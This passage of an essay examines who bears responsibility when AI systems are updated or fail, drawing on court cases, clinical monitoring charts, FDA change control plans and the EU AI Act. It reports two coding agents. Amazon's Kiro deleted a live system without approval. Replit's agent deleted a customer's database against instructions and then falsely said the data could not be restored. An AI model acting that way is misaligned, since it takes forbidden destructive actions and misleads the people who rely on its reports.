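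Users do similar work without pay from the developer. If 200 clinicians at a hypothetical hospital each spent five minutes a day correcting their sepsis software's output, they would contribute almost 17 hours of work a day. The hospital would pay for that time, and the software company would get a less harmful product. Chatbot users do part of the quality control in their own time, and some also pay for a subscription.

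This work can also hide a bad update. If the number of errors doubles and the clinicians catch all the new ones, their workload grows, but patients come to no extra harm and the hospital's incident reports look the same. When a clinician finally misses an error, the hospital can cite months of good results as evidence that the software was fine. Medsker and Virmani do not measure how much of this work users do, but a deployer could estimate it by recording how often people correct or reject an output.

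### The operator of Uber's test car

Most of the best-known disputes, including those involving Uber, Tesla, Air Canada and Amazon, are about whether a person should have checked a system, not whether an update had made it worse. Only the lawsuit against OpenAI includes a prominent allegation that the company weakened a product already in use.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but video showed her looking down shortly before the impact. Within days the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. But as Elish recounts, investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. Uber also disabled the car's original safety features, including automatic braking, whenever its own software was driving.

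The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which had settled with members of the victim's family soon after the crash. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, so no jury compared her conduct with the company's.

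*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats the operator as a moral crumple zone because the automated system also failed to identify the woman. That fairly describes who faced charges, but the operator was still partly to blame, since watching the road was her job and she could have braked. Uber could have left automatic braking on, and it had reason to expect that someone watching a car drive itself for hours would sometimes look away. Uber paid a settlement, but only the operator was convicted.

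### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2019 a Tesla driving with its Autopilot software on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

Tesla argued that the driver was solely to blame. He had agreed to supervise the car, he was not looking at the road, and he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the software's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had allowed drivers to use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

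In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla rejected the verdict and said it would appeal.

The jury found the driver twice as much at fault as Tesla, which fits the experiments. But it still held Tesla responsible for its design and warnings, even though the driver had a duty to supervise the car. Most of the damages against Tesla were punitive. The driver had settled with the plaintiffs separately, so the award doesn't show what each side finally paid.

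### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a death in his family. Air Canada's website chatbot indicated that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused him the discount.

Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of its website, which the chatbot had linked to. It also denied liability for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal said this amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 it rejected both arguments, finding that the company was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to know that one part was more accurate than another. According to Medsker and Virmani, the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.

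Moffatt could have opened the link in a minute, whereas a clinician has no such easy way to check a sepsis score. The tribunal's reasoning therefore applies even to people who are able to check. Under that reasoning, a company that offers information to the public should not expect people to check it against the company's other information. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, and Moffatt could easily prove his loss because he had kept a screenshot.

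### Amazon's outage and Replit's deleted database

Amazon applied a similar argument to its own staff when it described AI-related outages as user error. Medsker and Virmani describe one outage in December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a fault in a service that customers use to track their spending. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the live system without asking for approval, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon said that an engineer's permissions had been broader than they should have been.

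Medsker and Virmani think no human could have prevented the failure. This seems too strong, because narrower permissions would have stopped the agent. Amazon also required two people to approve such changes by human engineers, but had not extended the rule to its AI agent. Medsker and Virmani rely on an incident database and a company blog, and they do not mention an update to Kiro as a cause.

The coding company Replit responded differently in 2025 after its agent deleted a customer's live database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, had explicitly told the agent not to touch live data. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate test data from live data, improve recovery and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. Lemkin had taken the care a user could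 take when instructing the agent, but only Replit could make its software enforce the instruction.

### OpenAI's misuse defence in Raine

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California court. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him harmful information over several months. In an amended complaint that October, they also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its instructions on conversations about suicide before his death, to keep users engaged.

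OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer the following month, arguing that his "misuse" and unauthorised use of ChatGPT at least partly caused any harm. It cited terms that barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These are both sides' claims in a lawsuit, not court findings.

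OpenAI's defence holds users responsible for more than checking an answer for accuracy. A safeguard for people in a mental health crisis has to work when their judgement is impaired, so it can't depend on that judgement. If the user in this case deliberately evaded the safeguard, as OpenAI contends, that could affect how a court assigns fault. But if the company did weaken the instructions, neither he nor his parents could have seen the change, and a clause in the terms about proper use would not have told them about it.

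### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Sometimes it is right to hold the user responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and his firm filed a document citing court decisions that did not exist. The airline's lawyers told the court they could not find the decisions. The two lawyers responsible for the filing still stood by the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed. The lawyer who used ChatGPT said he had not realised it could invent cases.

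In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool for assistance was not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure what they file is accurate. Their opponents had told them what was wrong, they could have looked up each case in a legal database in a few minutes, and they had the authority to withdraw the document.

An update to ChatGPT would not have changed the lawyer's duty to check its citations. A lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists without knowing which version produced the citation or how often the system is wrong. A tenant can look up a notice period in the same way. A clinician can't check a risk score like this, because no database lists the correct score for her patient.

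A developer could share responsibility if it sold a research tool to lawyers by claiming its citations were reliable. But the lawyer would still have to read a case before relying on it, because the court and the client depend on him to do so and have no contract with the developer.

### Disputes that never reach a court

These cases show that companies often argue that the user should have checked, and that tribunals and juries may reject that argument or accept only part of it. We can't tell from them how often users are blamed unfairly, because the disputes that reach a court are not a random sample. Medsker and Virmani observe that Moffatt's claim succeeded because he was an identifiable victim with a distinct loss and a single clear cause, and because a suitable tribunal existed. Many harms from a changed system would lack at least one of these conditions. For example, if an update makes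 a model miss one more case of sepsis among 100 patients, the family of a patient whose sepsis was missed can't easily tell whether the earlier version would have caught it.

Settlements also hide cases, including some of the strongest. Elish warns that people may not use their legal rights if they believe they were at fault. The studies by Nyilasy and colleagues make this more plausible, since participants held themselves more responsible when they imagined working with AI. A user who blames her own prompt or carelessness is unlikely to call a lawyer or appear in any count of disputes.

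More evidence may come from lawsuits now under way. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, report that AI companies face cases heading towards juries, and that the companies' own records will give opposing lawyers plenty of material. They expect company lawyers to discourage frank public warnings, because a warning can help prove that the company foresaw the harm. The same pressure could make release notes less informative, since a developer that admits an update made its model worse for some patients gives plaintiffs evidence they would need.

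## Monitoring and change control by those who hold the data

A lawsuit comes after a faulty update has hurt someone. A hospital that stores the software's outputs with its patients' outcomes can find the fault much earlier, and the developer can sometimes find it before release. But someone must be responsible for checking, with a rule for deciding when something is wrong and the power to act on it.

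### A hospital that monitors its own software

Suppose the hospital in the sepsis example decides to monitor its software and control changes to it properly. It first puts one person in charge, perhaps its head of clinical informatics, and gives her paid time for the work and the authority to switch the software off. Without that authority, she would have to persuade a committee while patients kept receiving bad scores.

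Before clinicians start using the software, the owner runs it on the records of several thousand past patients and measures how often it is right, both overall and for groups such as the elderly. These figures are the *baseline*. Once the software is in use, trained records staff find out what happened to each patient and store the outcome with the software's output and version number, so the owner can tell which model made which errors.

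The owner also sets an alarm rule before she sees the results, because afterwards she might be tempted to explain away a bad month.

After an alarm, the right remedy depends on the cause. If the errors began on the day of an update, the owner can ask the developer to restore the old version. If a laboratory has started reporting a test in different units, she needs to repair the data feed, and a new model would not help. A gradual change in the hospital's patients is a reason to retrain the model. If she can't find the cause quickly and patients are at risk, she should pause the software. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes a method that could help her trace a change to its likely source, using a map that engineers make of how the data, the software and its surroundings affect one another.

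The owner then tells clinicians what went wrong, which dates and patients were affected, and what they should do now. Some patients the faulty version assessed may need another examination.

The deployer of a chatbot has no medical outcomes to collect, but its staff could grade a random sample of answers every day and apply the same kind of alarm rule to the grades.

### The cumulative sum chart

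The earlier calculation, which required about 150 patients, was for a single comparison at the end of a count. The owner would rather look every day, and a *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart lets her do that. It keeps a running score:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + w_t)

S_t is the score after patient t, and it starts at zero. The amount w_t depends on whether the software was right about that patient:

- wrong: w_t = ln(e₁/e₀)
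- right: w_t = ln((1 − e₁)/(1 − e₀))

Here e₀ is the normal error rate and e₁ is the higher rate the owner wants to catch. Each w_t is the logarithm of how much more likely the result would be at the higher rate than at the normal one. If e₀ is 5 per cent and e₁ is 10 per cent, a wrong output adds ln 2, or 0.693, and a correct one adds ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.054. If we divide both by 0.054 and round, each error adds 13 points and each correct output subtracts 1, and the score never goes below zero.

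At the normal error rate, the system averages one error and 19 correct outputs for every 20 patients. Together these lower the score by 6 points, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At the higher rate, the system averages two errors and 18 correct outputs, which raise the score by 8 points for every 20 patients.

In this invented run, the alarm level is 70 points and the developer replaces the model after patient 40. The table shows only the patients for whom the software was wrong.

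| Patient | 20 | 50 | 58 | 63 | 75 | 80 | 92 | 97 | 104 | 110 | 117 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0 | 0 | 6 | 15 | 17 | 26 | 28 | 37 | 44 | 52 | 59 |
| Score after | 13 | 13 | 19 | 28 | 30 | 39 | 41 | 50 | 57 | 65 | 72 |

The error at patient 20 has no lasting effect, because 13 correct outputs cancel it. The alarm comes at patient 117, which is 77 patients after the update. This is quicker than the chart's average of about 140 patients to catch a rise in the error rate from 5 to 10 per cent. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long record of good performance before the update would not have delayed the alarm.

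With the alarm at 70 points, the chart would also give a false alarm about once in every 2,700 patients. A deployer that collects 1,000 outcomes a week would get one every two or three weeks, and its staff would soon stop taking them seriously. Raising the level to 125 points would reduce false alarms to about one a year. Catching a real decline would then take about 280 patients on average, twice as many as before, but the deployer would still collect that many outcomes in two days.

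### When successful treatment hides the result

As described earlier, successful treatment can make a correct warning look wrong on a chart like this. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the real example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that reduced deaths in hospital by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics. Clinicians' use of TREWS depended on their earlier experience with it, so its effect on outcomes could change over time even if the model did not.

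Their solution is to chart only untreated patients and to compare each outcome with the risk that patients with that score normally have. In a simplified form, the chart's value is

C_t = max over s ≤ t of |(y_s − p_s) + … + (y_t − p_t)|

where y is 1 if the patient developed the condition and 0 if not, and p is the expected risk. Suppose ten untreated patients each have a 10 per cent risk. If one of them develops sepsis, that patient adds 0.9 and the other nine subtract 0.1 each, so the total is zero. If two develop sepsis, the total is 1. Since nobody knows when a decline might have begun, the program tries every possible starting patient s and keeps the largest total. The full method also multiplies each difference by facts about the patient, such as the score itself, which helps it to detect a fault that affects mainly high scores.

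The alarm level also changes, because the mix of untreated patients changes with clinicians' trust in the software. The program simulates many sets of outcomes for the patients who went untreated, as if performance had not changed, and sets the alarm at a level that charts of these simulated outcomes rarely cross.

In an earlier version of the paper, Feng and colleagues add that the developer of a system that keeps learning must not use the same patients' data both to update the model and to monitor it. A hospital that retrains its software would have to set some patients' data aside for monitoring, which leaves less for each purpose.

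Feng's team tested the method in simulations, mostly with the chance of a false alarm set at 10 per cent. It detected large declines more reliably than small ones. Detection usually took longer when the simulated clinicians trusted the model more. A rival method, which gives extra weight to the kinds of patients who seldom go untreated, detected nothing at the highest level of trust, even though the team had given it each patient's exact probability of treatment, which no real hospital would know.

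Retraining delayed alarms in some of the simulations because it corrected the model after a small shift before the chart had built up enough evidence for an alarm. After a large shift, retraining was too slow to prevent an alarm. In simulations with retraining but no shift, the alarm rate never exceeded 20 per cent.

A case study of a monitoring chart used the records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. A model was trained on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia, and was then locked. The later records were replayed as if the model were being monitored live from December 2019. The chart gave an alarm in late 2020. By then the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who came in for surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The chart could not show which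 of these had caused the alarm.

When the team kept retraining the model and monitored it from October 2020, they found no decline. The model's ability to rank patients by risk rose from 0.54 to 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Feng and colleagues see this as evidence that developers can safely combine continual learning with monitoring. The result is encouraging but modest, since the model performed poorly throughout and the two monitoring periods started ten months apart. The team also assumed, as explained earlier, that treatment decisions do not bias the comparison. Four of the six researchers work for the FDA, which partly funded the work, though the paper doesn't represent the agency's official view.

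### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Monitoring finds a bad update after clinicians have started using it. A regulator can also control which updates a developer releases. In the United States, a developer that wants to make a significant change to an authorised medical device normally needs new authorisation from the FDA. Under the most common route, the developer shows that the new version is substantially equivalent to the one already on sale.

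Price points out that, under this comparison, version B can count as equivalent to version A, and version C to version B, without C being equivalent to A. For example, if each of six updates missed half a percentage point more sepsis cases than the version before it, every step might look acceptable, but the last version would miss three percentage points more than the original.

A *predetermined change control plan* lets a developer get approval for a series of changes in advance. The FDA authorises the changes as part of the original marketing application, so the developer need not file a new application for each one, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the plan's three main parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. A plan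 for the sepsis software might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain up to four times a year on recent adult patients, with the same inputs and the same purpose |
| Methods | Test each version on 20,000 patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. Release it only if it catches at least as many cases as both the current and the original version, overall and in each listed group of patients |
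| Assessment of effects | Weigh better accuracy against extra alerts and disruption to clinicians. Release to two hospitals first and keep the old version ready |

Comparing each new version with the original would prevent the gradual decline that Price describes. If a new version failed any of the tests, the developer could not release it under the plan.

Price gives an example, based on the FDA's guidance, of software that helps clinicians assess skin lesions from photographs. Under its plan, the developer could extend the software to more smartphone cameras if they met set specifications and passed the tests. It could not sell the software directly to patients without a new application, because that would change the software's intended use.

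The plans do not yet cover adaptive systems, and Price reports that the FDA had not authorised any. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies unplanned change as another gap. A plan sets out how the developer should release a retrained model, but includes much less guidance for when the hospital's patients change and the current model becomes less accurate with no obvious sign.

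The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a new final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the guidance as covering all three main routes to market, labelling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new application. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard caution that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Developers can therefore use the guidance to learn what the FDA expects, but it does not oblige them to submit a plan.

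It is hard to tell how many devices have a plan. Price writes that the FDA had authorised more than 1,350 AI-enabled devices by January 2026, but he does not say how many of them have one, and he describes the scheme as still in development.

### What reaches the FDA after release

The FDA cannot see how each version performs, which makes even a good plan more worrying as a form of self-regulation. Its main source of information is a database of reports on injuries, deaths and malfunctions. Manufacturers submit almost 97 per cent of reports on medical devices. Hospitals must report some serious events but not malfunctions, and individual clinicians and patients have no legal duty to report anything.

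Price cites a study of reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023, 98 per cent of which concerned just five devices. Most described the problem only as a "malfunction". Across all medical devices, almost a third of reports arrive late, most of those by more than six months. A developer that updates its software every quarter might have released two more versions by the time such a report arrives.

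Prompt reporting matters because faults often appear early, with 43.4 per cent of AI device recalls taking place within a year of FDA clearance. But even prompt and detailed reports of single events would rarely reveal a general fall in accuracy. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in actual use, including how to detect drift. The request is a step towards better monitoring, but it imposes no new duties.

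### What European radiologists recommend

*AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) sets out 12 statements from the European Society of Radiology on what hospitals and vendors should do for each other. At least 75 per cent of a panel of 14 experts supported each statement over two rounds of voting.

The society wants the vendor to supply a monitoring platform on the day the hospital starts using a device. The platform should show the device's original accuracy, with margins of error, beside its current performance. Any hospital that uses the device should be able to request combined figures from all the hospitals using it, which gives small hospitals some of the advantage of pooled data. The vendor should also review the results every six to twelve months and present them in a form that people without technical training can use.

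Some vendors now shift responsibility for monitoring onto users by relying on individual doctors to send in performance data voluntarily. Cuocolo and colleagues want the hospital to collect the data instead, through a partly automated system with dedicated staff. Doctors could still record problems in that system, where colleagues at the same hospital could see them.

Checking some devices requires extra data. If AI turns quick, grainy scans into clear ones, the hospital normally has no conventional image of the same patient to compare with the result. It would have to take some conventional images from time to time just for testing.

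These are experts' opinions about good practice, and the panel did not test whether hospitals that follow them catch more faults. The society admits that current practice falls far short. European law already requires monitoring in principle, but Cuocolo and colleagues write that the requirements are "not enacted upon" because the standards are unclear. In a survey they cite, only 29 per cent of respondents who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with the rules on devices and monitoring.

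### Proposals from 2026 and what anyone has tried

*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) proposes that a hospital review a model if its ability to rank patients falls by more than 5 per cent, or if one measure of the error in its predicted risks rises by more than 15 per cent. Alerts would come in three grades: yellow for investigating, orange for recalibrating the model and red for returning to the previous version. A person would review the likely effect on patients before the hospital acted.

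They also set levels for the *population stability index*, which measures how far the mix of patients has changed. For each group, one subtracts the old share from the new share, multiplies the result by the logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and adds up the results. If patients over 75 rose from 20 to 35 per cent of the total, the index would be

0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) − 0.15 × ln(0.65/0.80) ≈ 0.115

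Al-Horani and Tadesse propose investigating when the index exceeds 0.1 and retraining the model when it exceeds 0.2. The first threshold seems sensible, because the index can give an early warning without outcome data. Automatic retraining is harder to justify. The model may work just as well for older patients, and retraining it would then disrupt clinicians' work and risk new errors for no benefit.

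Their suggested timetable would also be difficult for small hospitals. They recommend retraining every six to twelve months on at least 5,000 patient encounters. A deployer with 1,000 encounters a week would have enough in five weeks, but a hospital with 50 would need almost two years. They say, though, that each institution must adjust the levels to its own patients and tolerance for risk.

Lee and colleagues propose a broader scheme in which developers, hospitals and regulators share the checking throughout a product's life. They think South Korea is well placed to do this, because it has national insurance claims data and almost all its hospitals use electronic records. A public body could look for declines in performance across the whole population without giving patients' records to developers. They recognise that this would raise privacy concerns and concentrate a lot of control in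 one place.

| Arrangement | What supports it so far |
|---|---|
| CUSUM method of Feng and colleagues | Simulations and a replay of past records |
| FDA change control plans | An official route to market, with little public evidence on results |
| FAMOS monitoring platform, described earlier | A live test at two NHS trusts, during which no vendor updated its model |
| Radiology recommendations in Cuocolo and colleagues | Agreement among 14 experts |
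| Alarm levels from Al-Horani and Tadesse | A proposal on paper |
| Shared scheme of Lee and colleagues | A proposal on paper |

This is typical of the field. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of tools for running AI responsibly and found many designs and prototypes but few long-term tests in real use. The technology for some of the work exists. One system in their review detected changes in network traffic within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. However, it checked for changes in data and in the model's behaviour, not in outcomes, which take longer to arrive.

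### What users should receive

Clinicians and other users need to know about changes that affect their work, but they do not need to see the charts. A useful notice gives the date, the version number, the reason for the change, and any group of patients or kind of question for which the system now behaves differently. The owner should send it before the change, except in an emergency, and combine minor changes into one notice so that people keep reading the notices.

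The best source for such a notice is a report that compares the old and new versions on the same cases. For example, the developer could run both versions of the sepsis software on 10,000 past patients.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,300 | 200 |
| **Old version wrong** | 300 | 200 |

A typical release note would mention only that accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent. The table also shows 200 new errors. If the developer found that 150 of them were in patients on kidney dialysis, it could repair the model before release. If it had a good reason to release the model anyway, the hospital could tell clinicians to rely less on the score for those patients.

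The problems Hatherley identified also limit these reports. A report shows how often outputs changed, but usually not why one patient's score rose from 12 to 19 per cent. It also depends on an agreed definition of sepsis, which doctors lack. A report on a system that changes every other day would soon be out of date, which is a reason to update less often, at least where people's safety depends on knowing how the software behaves.

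A hospital should also be able to stay on a fixed version for a stated period, such as six months, while its staff learn how the software behaves and test the next version. The period needs an end date because a locked model can become less accurate as the hospital's patients change. The developer would still need to be able to make urgent repairs during that time. Programmers who use hosted language models can often request a dated version, but this only helps if the provider serves the version they requested. Together AI redirected requests for one model to a different one.

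Rollback lets the hospital return to the previous version if a new one performs badly. The developer has to keep the old version running, or ready to run, and both should practise the switch before they need it. Rolling back is not always safe. If the developer retrained the model because the hospital had bought new scanners, the old version may be worse than the faulty new one, and the hospital should pause the software instead. Clinicians need notice of a rollback too.

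Finally, users need a way to complain that leads to action. The software can attach the version number, the time and the output to each complaint, so that the clinician only has to write what looked wrong. The owner should reply by a set date and look for complaints that share a version or a type of patient. Three complaints about dialysis patients in a week are a good reason to check the outcomes of all dialysis patients that month, even though they prove little by themselves. When users complained about Claude in August 2025, version and routing details on each report might have helped Anthropic see the pattern sooner.

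### Developers who check their own work

Under a change control plan, the developer trains the new model, tests it and decides whether it has passed. Lee and colleagues note that the American approach puts a lot of trust in manufacturers to monitor themselves. A developer that has promised customers a new version by a certain date has a reason to count a borderline result as a pass.

The plan partly limits this, because the developer has to choose the tests and pass marks before it sees the results. Hospitals can add a further check by keeping their own record of outputs and outcomes. Price describes a proposal from the Coalition for Health AI for a national network of independent laboratories, which would test models before release and keep checking them afterwards. A laboratory could keep its test patients secret, so no developer could tune a model to them.

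Vendors can obstruct outside checks by withholding data. A hospital can record the outputs its clinicians see, but only the vendor knows the baseline results, the date of each change and how the software performs elsewhere. A large hospital group may be able to get a contract that requires the vendor to share this information, but a small hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

### The cost of monitoring and who does the work

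Price reports that insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring, so hospitals with little money can't afford it and richer ones have little incentive to do it. He cites a 2017 estimate that validating a kidney model and fitting it into one hospital's routine cost $90,000, compared with more than $215,000 to develop it from scratch. The estimate covers only initial costs. He suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, could pay for AI use on condition that hospitals share data on how well it works.

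The largest continuing expense may be finding out the true outcomes. If a trained member of staff needs five minutes per patient, a deployer with 1,000 patients a week would need 83 hours of staff time each week, or more than two full-time employees. Checking a random 200 instead would take about 17 hours. With the alarm at 125 points, that sample would reveal a rise in errors from 5 to 10 per cent in about ten days on average.

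A small hospital with 50 outcomes a week could check them all in about four hours. With the alarm at 70 points, it would catch the same rise in about three weeks and have roughly one false alarm a year. Even with small numbers, it could therefore detect a large decline that affects everyone, but it would struggle to detect smaller declines or those in a single group of patients. It might also have nobody who could set up the chart or investigate an alarm. Al-Horani and Tadesse warn that patients in rural and poor areas could end up with less protection because monitoring expertise is concentrated in large academic centres. Several small hospitals could share a monitoring service with one expert, as long as it kept each hospital's results separate.

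False alarms become a bigger burden as hospitals buy more AI tools. A hospital with 30 AI tools that each raise one false alarm a year would have to investigate one about every 12 days. Each investigation takes staff time, and if the owner pauses a tool that is working well, patients lose its benefit. The owner could reserve the most sensitive alarm settings for tools whose errors are dangerous and hard to see.

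All this work can easily fall to the clinician again. A hospital that does not want to pay records staff might add "correct" and "incorrect" buttons to every sepsis alert and call the clicks monitoring. The clinician would have to answer before she knew the outcome, so the hospital would be measuring how often she agreed with the software. An update that made the software's errors more convincing could increase the share of alerts marked "correct". Nirujan and colleagues found that few of the studies they reviewed set out who is responsible for human review or how it fits into normal work. Unless the hospital settles both questions and pays for the time, the named owner may exist only in its policy documents, and the clinician will again be checking the software alone.

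## Laws that put the duty back on developers and deployers

A hospital may face no consequences for neglecting its own monitoring policy, and a developer may face none for skipping a test unless someone traces an injury to the untested version. Legislators can change this by requiring the checks or by making organisations liable for harm they could have prevented.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way is to put each loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff proposed putting the loss on the party best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison.

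In an invented example, 100 hospitals and 5,000 clinicians use the sepsis software. Each update has a one in ten chance of causing injuries valued at €2 million in total, so the expected loss is €200,000 per update.

| Who checks | How | Cost per update | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Tests the new version on stored records | €40,000 | €180,000 |
| The hospitals | Each spends €10,000 on its own check after release | €1,000,000 | €100,000 |
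| The clinicians | Each spends two extra hours, at €50 an hour | €500,000 | €40,000 |

Only the developer's check costs less than the harm it prevents. If the law makes the developer pay for injuries, the developer will run the check to save money. Hospitals and clinicians have no sensible way to reduce that expense if the law makes them pay instead.

Under this kind of *strict liability*, a court doesn't have to decide whether the developer was careless. If the test cost €250,000, the developer would skip it and compensate the victims. That is acceptable on cost alone, but money is poor compensation for a death, so regulators have reason to require some tests whatever they cost.

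By the economist Ronald Coase's reasoning, the parties would agree on the cheapest precaution by themselves if bargaining cost nothing. A large hospital group might persuade the developer to test each update. But the patient has no contract with the developer and doesn't know that an update is coming.

### Objections to making developers pay

Users and deployers control much of the context in which an AI system operates. If a hospital's laboratory starts reporting results in different units, the software may go wrong even though the developer changed nothing. The hospital is the cheapest avoider of that loss because it could have prevented it with a phone call. Calabresi's principle therefore doesn't make one party liable for everything a product does. Some accidents also require two mistakes, as when an update makes a car brake late while the driver is reading a message. The law can then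 hold the manufacturer liable and still reduce the driver's compensation if her carelessness contributed to her injuries.

Full protection may also make people careless. A programmer who knows that someone will pay for lost work has less reason to keep a backup, even though making one takes minutes. This worry is weaker when people risk injury themselves, because few drivers would accept a crash in return for compensation. A clinician isn't hurt when her patient is, but she can still lose her job or licence for ignoring an obvious problem. It seems reasonable to leave users with some of the loss if they neglect a specific task they could have done.

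The hardest objection is that strict duties may discourage useful updates. Suppose an update would prevent 50 deaths a year and cause five. The developer might have to compensate five families, but the 50 people it saved wouldn't know to pay it anything. If the developer can't charge more for the better version, it may keep selling the old one. Lawmakers can offset this by also making developers liable for failing to issue a necessary update and by letting them get routine changes approved in advance, as the EU does in two separate laws.

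### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The most demanding duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products such as medical devices if the product needs an outside assessment. The sepsis software would usually qualify, but an ordinary chatbot would not. The Act also doesn't count people who use AI privately as deployers, so the rules below do little for the tenant with her rent question. Cars have their own approval legislation, and only a few articles of the Act apply to them directly.

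The Act calls the developer the "provider". Before releasing a high-risk system, the developer must show through a *conformity assessment* that the system meets the requirements. These are the main duties relevant to a changing system:

| Task | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, overrule and stop it | Assign competent, trained people who have authority and support |
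| Monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Monitor it according to the instructions, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Danger | Correct, disable or withdraw the system | Suspend use, and tell the developer and the authorities |
| Changes | Repeat the assessment after a substantial modification | Take over the developer's duties if it makes such a modification itself |

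The developer must look for problems rather than wait for complaints. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, the law firm's copy of the provision on post-market monitoring, requires a monitoring system that "actively and systematically" gathers data on performance. The data can come from deployers or elsewhere, and the developer must use it to check that the AI system still complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this monitoring as key to dealing with the risks of AI systems that keep learning.

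Deployers have narrower duties than developers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer such as a hospital must monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. It must stop using the system if it has reason to think following those instructions may create a serious enough risk. It must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the developer.

The minimum period for keeping logs can be too short to detect a gradual decline. By the earlier calculation, a hospital that collects 50 outcomes a week needs more than a year to detect a fall in accuracy from 95 to 94 per cent. If the hospital deleted its logs after six months and kept no other record, it would lose the evidence before it had enough to detect the fall.

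The Act also covers feedback loops. Article 15, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will influence later inputs. That wording fits a hiring system that learns from its own unfair rejections, but it fits the sepsis loop less well, because there the software's warning was right and the misleading data came from successful treatment. A developer could argue that no output was biased, but would still have to meet the Act's general requirements on accuracy and monitoring, so ignoring the loop would be risky.

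### Substantial modifications and changes fixed in advance

A developer that makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment. The Act defines this as a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the duty applies even if only the current deployer goes on using the modified system.

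Because a system that learns every day could not go through a new assessment each time, the Act exempts changes that the developer determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. The FDA's change control plans take a similar approach. For instance, a developer might document that its sepsis model will adjust to each hospital's patients, use the same inputs, and reject any adjustment that makes it miss more cases. Changes within those limits need no new assessment. If the model also began to estimate the risk of stroke, its purpose would have changed and the exemption would not apply.

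Changes inside the limits can still alter how much a clinician should rely on an output. Ferrario and Hatherley think the Act identifies which changes a developer must document and monitor, but gives too little guidance on how to make them understandable to different users. The Act requires the instructions for use to describe the changes fixed in advance, so a hospital can know from the start that its software will adapt to local patients. But a clinician can't learn from those instructions when the software has adapted.

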